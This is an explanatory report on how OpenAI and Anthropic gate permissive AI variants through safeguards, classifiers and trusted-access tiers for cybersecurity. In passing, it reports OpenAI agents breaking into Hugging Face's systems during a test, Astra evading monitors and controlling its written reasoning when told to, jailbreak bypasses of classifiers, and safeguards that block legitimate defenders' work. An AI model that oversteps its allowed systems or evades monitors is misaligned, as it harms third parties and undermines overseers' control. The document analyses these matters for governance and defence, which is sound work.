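# Governing specialized AI model variants with different safeguards and access tiers

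## What a specialized model variant is

A specialized model variant is a version of an AI model that differs from the general version in training, safeguards, or both. Safeguards are everything that limits harmful use, from refusals trained into the model to the contract a customer signs. In 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released general versions of their strongest models to the public and kept other variants for selected customers. Some variants serve one profession. For example, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is for vetted biology researchers. Many variants are permissive variants, which answer requests in a sensitive field that the general version refuses or blocks.

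Developers keep several versions because much of the work in these fields is dual-use, meaning that it is useful for protection or research but also for causing harm. Suppose a hospital learns of a software flaw in one of its servers. Installing the fix means taking the server offline for a night, so an engineer first wants to know whether anyone could really break in through the flaw. She asks an AI model to write an exploit, a short program that tries to do so. An attacker who has found the same server needs the same program and may ask for it in the same words. Only the engineer has the right to test the server, and the request does not show which of them sent it.

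OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which can come from someone about to repair the code or someone about to attack it. The company conceded that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered good-faith work. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive. By the summer of 2026, many security defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

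A developer that offers two versions of a model can decide what to allow based on who is asking, rather than having to give an engineer and an attacker the same answer. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described OpenAI's policy as putting less effort into restricting what models do and more into verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. A program that gives vetted users a permissive variant is known as trusted access. Such programs often have several access tiers, levels of permission that determine which variant a user gets and under what conditions.

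### Four ways to make a variant

Some variants of a model differ in capability, while others have the same capabilities and differ only in which requests they refuse or in what the surrounding system blocks.

The most obvious way to make a specialized variant is to train a finished general model on more material from one field, to try to improve its ability there. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security variant of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the variant did better than Sol on some security tests and worse on others.

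A developer can also train a model to refuse less. When a developer trains a model to decline requests, such as one to steal passwords, that tendency becomes part of the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. Reducing refusals therefore takes another round of training and produces a different set of parameters. The model becomes more willing to comply, but its ability stays about the same. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to be more skilled and to refuse less, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much each change contributes to a better result.

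The third method, switching off classifiers for certain users, needs no training. A classifier is a smaller AI system outside the model that reads requests and answers and flags or blocks those in a restricted field. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists several kinds used for GPT-5.6. Some scan conversations and block unsafe answers in real time, and others watch the model's internal activity and can stop an answer halfway through. The card also lists automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. After a flag, the system can refuse the request or hand it to a less capable model, called a fallback. Anthropic built its pair of 2026 models this way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes Claude Fable 5, the public model, and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, but requests to Fable pass through classifiers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that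 a flagged request can go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Switching a classifier off changes only what the user is permitted to do. The developer can do it account by account and reverse it without retraining.

A request has to get past both a model's trained refusals and its classifiers, so removing one leaves the other in place. In OpenAI's test on a set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its classifiers on and 2.0% under the access tier that removes them, because the model itself still refused nearly all the requests. Classifiers also matter because users can sometimes talk a model out of its refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests on the company's own jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, and its successor GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, which still leaves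 about one attempt in twelve for the classifiers to catch.

The two safeguards are also becoming harder to distinguish. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes a refusal boundary that the company can tighten for users it flags as potentially high risk. The same set of parameters then supports more than one level of refusal, and the system around the model selects which level applies.

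Finally, a developer can leave dangerous material out of training so that the model never acquires the ability. The Chinese developer Moonshot did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The method suits open-weight models like that one, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because a downloaded copy comes without the developer's classifiers and account rules, and users can retrain it not to refuse. But it withholds the ability from the hospital's engineer as well as from the attacker, and it is difficult to do precisely. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) discusses an early, crude method related to this one. In 2019, OpenAI at first shared only the smaller versions of its GPT-2 model because it expected them to write less convincing fake news. They did, but they were also worse at most other tasks.

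### Capability thresholds

A permissive variant is unnecessary if the model cannot do much harm. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It is concerned with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its two levels are High and Critical. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes them, High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could open up unprecedented new ones.

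In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. A model is rated Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them across many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

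In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives a novice, someone with only basic technical training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This help is called uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a user could do with other tools. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, so a newer search engine or a rival's chatbot does not reduce the measured uplift. A model reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or if it could complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and without human involvement.

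A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

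OpenAI uses tests to place a model on this scale. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of a set of hard security puzzles, well above OpenAI's threshold for High. To see whether it was also Critical, the company let it work for days on widely used, well-defended software. It found promising flaws and got partway to exploiting some of them, but it never produced a complete working attack, and OpenAI left it at High. OpenAI reported that Astra did produce a complete attack in tests led by human experts, building a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

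A test of this kind has to account for refusals, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, and the company treats a score of 80% as the warning mark. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 83.8%. The second figure is an upper bound, since the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong, but it shows that whether the model reaches the warning mark depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. For similar reasons, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its biological content filters disabled.

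The thresholds have drawn criticism since the 2025 revision. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability and that the framework gave no details of the tests. The missing responses began to matter in practice on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical. The company was already tightening security after an accident during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) recounts that it then extended its monitoring and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it also began rewriting the framework. The large run restarted on August 28, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the determination, with safeguards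 that it judged sufficient. The threshold had some force, since OpenAI lost time and computing power because of it, but the company had set the threshold, run the tests, worked out the missing safeguards and approved them itself.

### System cards

Most of what the public knows about such decisions comes from system cards, the reports in which developers describe the risks they tested a model for, the results and the safeguards they added. These reports can be very long; the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. Developers also revise them after publication. The log at the top of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a correction to health results from tests that had been set up incorrectly, and the addition of appendices on products released weeks later.

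Variants make system cards harder to interpret, because a test result applies only to the configuration that the developer tested. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in public use, so the results understate the protection around the general version. They may be a better guide to a variant that vetted users access without classifiers. System cards can also come out after the variant does. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August with a summary of its test results and a promise to publish the system card later.

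### Structured access and differential access

Tiered release draws on two ideas that are older than the variants of 2026. The first is structured access, Shevlane's term for letting people use a model through a controlled service instead of giving them a copy. Shevlane points out that a model is both a file, which people can copy and share, and a tool, which they can use. Once a developer hands over the file, it cannot take it back, stop the recipient from passing it on, or allow only the good uses. If the model stays on the developer's computers, people can use the tool without holding the file. The developer can then require a login, watch for abuse, offer different tiers to different users, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

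Shevlane distinguished controls on use that are built into the software from those built into the procedure for getting access. A developer that did not want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical texts from the training data, or keep them and deny access to anyone who planned to use the model that way. He added that neither kind of control works unless the developer also prevents users from modifying or reproducing the model.

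Shevlane himself raised the obvious objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access. He also argued that open release spreads less power than it seems to, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say in how others use it. The second argument is good, but it does not answer the worry about companies. The first would answer it if such bodies existed and had real authority over releases.

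Unlike structured access, which concerns how users reach a model, differential access concerns which users should get priority. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed differential access for cybersecurity in May 2025, arguing that developers should shape access so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* sets out three approaches for rising levels of risk. Developers should promote wide use of low-risk capabilities, but manage access to medium-risk ones and give priority to certain defenders. They should deny access to the riskiest capabilities by default, except to a few selected defenders.

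The argument for this is that someone has to write, test and install a repair for every flaw an AI model finds, and a head start lets defenders do some of that work before attackers have a similar model. Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped write the proposal, revisited it a year later in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), after Anthropic had given an early Mythos model to a small group of organizations. They still thought managed access was useful, but wrote that it delays the benefits of new models, divides organizations into haves and have-nots, and makes a developer's claims about a model hard to verify, since few outsiders can try it. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, similarly argued in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limits on access can widen the gap between well-resourced organizations and everyone else.

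The strength of this objection depends on how many users the developer admits. Anthropic admitted about 40 organizations to its early Mythos model, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its own program, Axios reported. Admitting more users leaves fewer defenders without access, but it gives the developer more people to vet and makes it more likely to admit someone who would misuse the model. Access may also not help some defenders much. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals and utilities often lack the staff to use a powerful model.

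So a tier's name, or a developer's assurance that its users are trusted, is little help in judging a release. It is more useful to ask what the developer assessed, whether users received that same variant with the same safeguards, whom the developer admitted and on what evidence, and what it monitored after admitting them. Who checked the developer is usually hardest to establish. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that companies design these programs without a full view of the threats, some of which only governments with classified intelligence can see.

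## OpenAI's cybersecurity models and the Daybreak program

OpenAI's access program for security workers started in February 2026 with identity checks, and most of the people it admitted used the same model as everyone else. Over the next six months, the company added three variants trained to refuse less: GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber. As the variants became more permissive, OpenAI asked users for more proof of identity and better account security. In August, it sorted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

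### Trusted Access for Cyber

The program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI considered its most capable model yet for security work. OpenAI expected the model's trained refusals and classifiers to interrupt some developers and security professionals while the company adjusted these safeguards. People who verified their identity would be blocked less often. Willison (2026), a software developer, writes that verification requires a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only program.

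Verified users still had to follow OpenAI's ordinary rules, which prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It expected other developers to offer capable models soon, some of them open-weight, and wanted to move quickly so that defenders would have good tools first.

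In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that the company had trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. The variant could also do binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Security workers need this to examine malware, which rarely comes with source code. OpenAI offered the variant first to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. Users already in the program had to provide further evidence that they were defenders to get it.

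In the April announcement, OpenAI also warned of limits on customers whose requests it cannot see. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers. A security company has good reason to want this, since its requests can reveal unfixed flaws in its clients' systems. But it also means OpenAI cannot review past requests. OpenAI was especially wary of customers who reach its models through another company's platform, because it may know little about the user or the purpose of a request.

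OpenAI wanted to choose users by clear, objective criteria and to automate more of the process over time. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This approach makes sense for a program with thousands of members, and it gives a freelance researcher a fairer chance than a list of favored companies would. However, an identity check establishes only who someone is, not whether they have permission to test a particular hospital's server.

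### GPT-5.5-Cyber and an example from OpenAI

In May, OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company had trained this variant mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI now offered three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with classifiers that blocked less of their work, though the safeguards still stopped requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, under stronger verification and closer monitoring.

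OpenAI illustrated the levels with two linked requests. The first asked for a program to demonstrate a publicly known security flaw. GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards refused and offered safer help, while GPT-5.5 under trusted access wrote the program. The second asked the model to try the program on a live server. GPT-5.5 under trusted access declined and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into a test system.

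As OpenAI published them, neither request contained evidence that the user had permission to attack the server. OpenAI described both as authorized work, but GPT-5.5-Cyber received no more evidence of this than the version that declined. The assurance had to come from outside the conversation, through OpenAI's vetting of the customer and the customer's promise to keep to approved uses.

This makes a verified account valuable to an attacker, who can get past the identity check by stealing the login of someone who passed it. From June 1, OpenAI required individuals who used its most capable and permissive security models to turn on Advanced Account Security, which protects against phishing. Organizations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing. Attesting is easier for a large company with its own login system, but OpenAI has to rely on the company's word.

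OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on June 22, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). By then the variant was part of Daybreak, a broader effort that included software repair tools and partnerships with other organizations.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

GPT-5.6 Sol widened the gap between general and trusted access. OpenAI released it to the public in July, after a preview for 20 partners approved by the US government, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. OpenAI estimated that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The company acknowledged that the safeguards would also hinder harmless users. It let people retry blocked requests on a less capable model, but this was little help to defenders who needed the stronger one.

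On August 10, OpenAI introduced the two Daybreak tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models, including Sol, without the classifiers that block security requests. OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most defenders, whose work includes reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to intrusions and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red gives GPT-5.6-Cyber, the security variant of Sol, to people whose jobs include developing exploits or simulating attacks.

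Both tiers are open to individuals and organizations. OpenAI verifies their identity, restricts them to approved uses, monitors them and has them make legal statements about their work. From September 1 it also required every individual account to use a hardware security key, a physical device the user needs to log in, so that someone who steals only the password cannot get into the account. OpenAI was still working on better monitoring when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, and promised to introduce it in the following weeks.

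Approved users can also cause harm by accident, because these models often work as agents that run commands on a computer. OpenAI therefore "strongly" encouraged customers using Codex, its coding agent, to switch from a mode with full access to one called auto-review, in which an automated check examines risky actions before the agent takes them. It also advised them to keep agents away from the open internet and important systems, and to specify which systems an agent may touch. Although OpenAI made security keys compulsory, it left auto-review optional, which is surprising given that the company's own agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

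OpenAI also began to offer the tiers through other companies. On August 11, the day after the launch, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that customers could get both models through Amazon's cloud service. The Next Web, citing Axios, adds that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks could build the models into their security products and services. These arrangements could reach organizations that would never apply to OpenAI themselves. They also raise a problem OpenAI had pointed out in April, that vetting a partner does not by itself reveal much about the partner's customers.

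Approval for the Red tier can also outlast the model a customer applied for. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page for software developers, describes the tier as an alias, a fixed name that the company can point to its newest security variant. In early September the alias pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber. Customers need separate approval to use the tier, but OpenAI could then replace the model behind the name without asking them to apply again. Whether a new review is necessary would depend on how much more the new model can do.

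### What the completion rate measures

OpenAI used an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, to measure how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses. OpenAI counted how often each model responded to requests for advanced security work, such as combining several exploits into one attack, bypassing a login, or gaining more control over a system than a user should have. It also published the answers to one sample request, for a tool to bypass an operating system protection.

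| Model and access | Requests completed | Sample request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% | Refused |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | Refused |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% | Refused |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% | Helped |

As OpenAI describes the test, the rate measures how often a model responds, so a model could score well with code that does not work. OpenAI trained the new variant to refuse less because security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing them. The rise from 57.3% to 95.0% shows that this training succeeded, but not that the new variant is better at security work.

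The rate also doesn't measure how often a typical defender gets a refusal. The requests come from the most sensitive part of the field, and OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many there were or how it chose them. The rate therefore probably understates how useful Daybreak Blue is. Removing the classifiers barely changed Sol's rate on these requests because its trained refusals remained. Defenders reviewing code or checking a repair are less likely to meet those refusals, so removing the classifiers should help them more. The announcement doesn't include a completion rate for this everyday work, which would be more relevant to most of the program's users.

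OpenAI measured skill separately, with mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. It was also better at finding new flaws in open-source software and judging how serious they were. But Sol did better on another test, which required models to find flaws and write a report. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

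Sol also did best on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, or steps, and needed less text to solve the tasks. ExploitBench is harder than ExploitGym because more of the target's defenses stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. When OpenAI doubled the turn limit, the gap between the two models narrowed.

A model that refused 98% of the requests in one test came first in another that involves building exploits. The public version of Sol has this ability too, so anyone who got past its safeguards would have much of what GPT-5.6-Cyber offers without applying for access. The safeguards on the general version therefore matter at least as much as the vetting for the Red tier.

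OpenAI has also used GPT-5.6-Cyber on real software. It examined the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined. OpenAI told Google, which fixed the problem and gave it a public identification number. OpenAI also reported three critical flaws in a popular database, at least five in a mobile operating system, and more than 400 in the core of another operating system. It has not named these products because their makers are still working on fixes. The Next Web points out that outsiders can check the Chrome case but cannot yet track the hundreds of other findings.

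### Why the variant got the same rating as its base model

Before the August launch, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber for dangerous capability and rated it High in cybersecurity, the same as Sol. The variant was better at some of the specialized tasks that OpenAI had trained it for, but the company judged that the improvement wasn't enough to reach Critical. This judgment is plausible because the two models performed fairly similarly on the skill tests, and each did better on some of them.

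However, the rating is not much help in deciding who should have the variant. Sol with standard safeguards and GPT-5.6-Cyber have the same rating, although Sol completes 1.5% of the requests in OpenAI's test and GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95.0%. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model may be but not who may use it.

That is a slight overstatement, because the framework requires adequate safeguards for any model rated High, and identity checks and monitoring can count as safeguards. But once OpenAI has trained away most of a model's refusals, it has to rely mainly on these controls to prevent misuse, so they need testing as much as the model does. In August, OpenAI listed the controls on Daybreak accounts without publishing any test of them. A test might have shown, for example, how often the identity check accepts a false document, or how long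 OpenAI takes to notice a customer attacking someone else's systems.

At the launch, OpenAI promised a system card, which would have been the natural place for such results. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have published it. In the meantime, customers using the variant and outsiders trying to judge whether OpenAI had been right to release it had only the short summary in the announcement.

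### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

Three days before launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a general model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert judgment. OpenAI gathered more evidence during the delay that followed, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model the company rated Critical.

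Astra solved every task in ExploitBench. Since its training data might have contained some of the answers, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a browser and combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

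*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports similar results from tests that the security company Irregular ran in cooperation with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while Sol solved 34. This is a large improvement within about two months, although Astra still failed more than half of the challenges.

OpenAI's published figures for the new version of ExploitBench come from the version of Astra that Daybreak Blue users would have, which lacks the public version's classifiers. That is appropriate for rating the model's capability, but the figures would be a misleading measure of what an ordinary user can get from Astra.

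OpenAI prepared for the possibility that a malicious user could direct a model with these abilities to cause serious harm, or that the model could cause such harm through actions nobody had authorized. To counter malicious users, the company trained Astra to be harder to talk out of its refusals and extended its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations. To catch unauthorized actions, it had automated systems check Astra's reasoning and behavior whenever the model used tools. If these systems stop a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may review the action and continue, but a task started by another company's software ends.

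OpenAI expected these protections to cause more friction for legitimate users at first than it ultimately wanted, even in long tasks and in work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol could, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to try. However, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, so there should be fewer violations for the monitors to catch.

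Someone could also steal a copy of the model, and access tiers would not restrict its use. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's new restrictions included stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's parameters.

OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3, but planned to allow advanced cybersecurity work only for a small group of testers at first and for Daybreak Blue users later. Anyone could therefore use Astra, which was rated Critical, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was rated only High, remained limited to approved customers. This makes sense because the public version of Astra refuses the requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained to accept. OpenAI restricts the combination of ability and permissiveness, but has not published a scale for it.

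On the same day, the company promised $1 billion to help organizations that protect essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* lists training and technical support as well as subsidized access. The support may matter more than the discount to understaffed organizations.

### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra

On November 5, OpenAI introduced its next security variant, GPT-6 Cyber, which is based on Astra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026). OpenAI had designed earlier variants mostly to reduce refusals. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* puts more emphasis on limits, describing a model trained to find and confirm flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI also trained the model to be more cautious about users' intent.

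A variant that stays within its scope is safer for an honest customer, because the customer's agent is less likely to enter someone else's systems. The training gives less protection against a dishonest customer, who can tell the model that a target is in scope when it isn't. OpenAI therefore still needs to know whether customers are telling the truth, and it seems to have been careful about whom it admitted. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company at first offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers. This time OpenAI also published the system card with the launch, so customers could read about the variant's risks before using it.

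GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated general model, followed later that month. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers Astra and a new version of Sol, and includes tests for Critical capability in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's tier definitions, a general model like Astra belongs in Daybreak Blue, and the specialized GPT-6 Cyber belongs in Daybreak Red. It is unclear whether all Blue users can already use GPT-6.2 Astra without the standard classifiers, or whether OpenAI is again starting with selected testers.

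### Misuse by verified users

The best test of a trusted access program is how its members behave after they get in. OpenAI published no figures on this in its February, April, May or August announcements, such as how many verified accounts it has suspended or how often its monitors have flagged a verified user. It also did not disclose whether anyone has stolen a Daybreak account. This does not mean that misuse is common, but without such information outsiders cannot tell whether the vetting works.

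The announcements do include praise from customers. The technology chief of the security company SpecterOps, for example, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks. Such praise is useful evidence of the benefits, though OpenAI chose which customers to quote. It is not evidence about the risks, because a company that had misused the model would be unlikely to say so.

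OpenAI may not have a reliable figure itself. It can count suspended accounts, but an unauthorized break-in can look the same as an authorized test in the records of a conversation. To tell them apart, the company would have to know which systems each customer has permission to test and compare that list with what the customer's agents do. In May, OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about who users were, which systems they were targeting, and whether the work was authorized. The measures it has described in most detail since then, such as security keys, mainly help establish who is using the account.

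## Anthropic's Fable and Mythos: one model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model, and differ only in their classifiers and in who may use them. Anyone can use Fable, whose classifiers block most advanced security work. Mythos is for customers Anthropic has vetted, and has fewer restrictions in their field. OpenAI instead trains a separate security variant for the users it trusts most.

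This design simplifies testing, because results for one version also describe the underlying ability of the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports hacking skill only for Mythos, with its safeguards off, but those results also show what Fable could do if its classifiers failed. The main thing left to assess for Fable, the public version, is how easily someone could make those classifiers fail.

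### From Mythos Preview to version 5.2

Fable and Mythos grew out of a model that Anthropic at first kept from the public. On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

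Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations whose software many others depend on. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations joined them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Defenders would have only a short head start, since Anthropic expected other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

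On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. That potential harm is a good reason to help an organization, but it doesn't show that its staff will use the model responsibly. Each new organization also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

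Each new partner also adds a place where access can leak. In April, a small group from a private Discord community got into Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems, according to Tanium (2026), a security company citing Bloomberg. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* pointed out the tension between withholding a model as dangerous and giving it to some 200 organizations. Anthropic responded with the usual argument that defenders should get a head start.

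In the June 2 announcement, Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release. One week later, it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Anthropic attributed the change to months of work on the safeguards, so they must have been nearly ready when it made the announcement. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had also doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

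US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models from June 12 until July 1. Version 5.1 followed in September. With that release, Anthropic limited Mythos to US companies and individuals, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current version on November 9. It costs about a third as much per word as Mythos Preview did, which matters to defenders because searching for flaws can involve feeding the model a lot of code.

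### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose the hospital engineer who wants to test a flaw in her server asks Fable to write the exploit. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all requests and picks out those related to cybersecurity. It passes hers to a second classifier, a language model that Anthropic trained for this task. The system combines the two results to determine whether to block the conversation. If the conversation is blocked, most interfaces send her request to the fallback, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so she may still not get the exploit.

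In Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable gives attackers no more help than the older model. The tests support this conclusion for requests the classifiers catch, but they did not include users trying to evade the classifiers.

Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, then added variations that resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most, including attacks that other AI systems generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it thinks they make widespread abuse possible.

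The classifiers also have a deliberate safety margin. Anthropic sorts security requests into roughly three groups: harmless ones, ambiguous ones such as finding vulnerabilities, and clearly dangerous ones such as building a chain of exploits. When it launched Fable 5, it set the classifiers to block the second and third groups, along with any harmless requests that did not look very clearly safe.

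The margin is there partly because classifiers make mistakes. It means that a dangerous request that looks somewhat milder than it is will still be blocked. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, many of which get a model to do only one specific thing that it would otherwise refuse. If that thing lies within the margin, the jailbreak unlocks only something harmless. Anthropic is more concerned about narrow jailbreaks that unlock a harmful task, and most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful tasks.

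Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would block more harmless requests. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because, in its tests, weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable had found for the researchers. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

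Tests of these safeguards are encouraging but not conclusive. Before the June launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, made progress towards one in brief testing. For version 5.1, the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and found that they all consisted of help its policy allows. If so, any remaining weakness there is in the policy, and a more accurate classifier would not fix it.

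### The cost in false positives

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes correctly blocked requests, so the share of sessions with a false positive should be lower. But an average across all users isn't much use to security workers. Someone who repairs vulnerable software may trigger a cyber classifier every day, and the average also counts people who may never trigger one, such as those using Fable to edit essays. The figure also predates the stricter classifier Anthropic introduced with the July relaunch.

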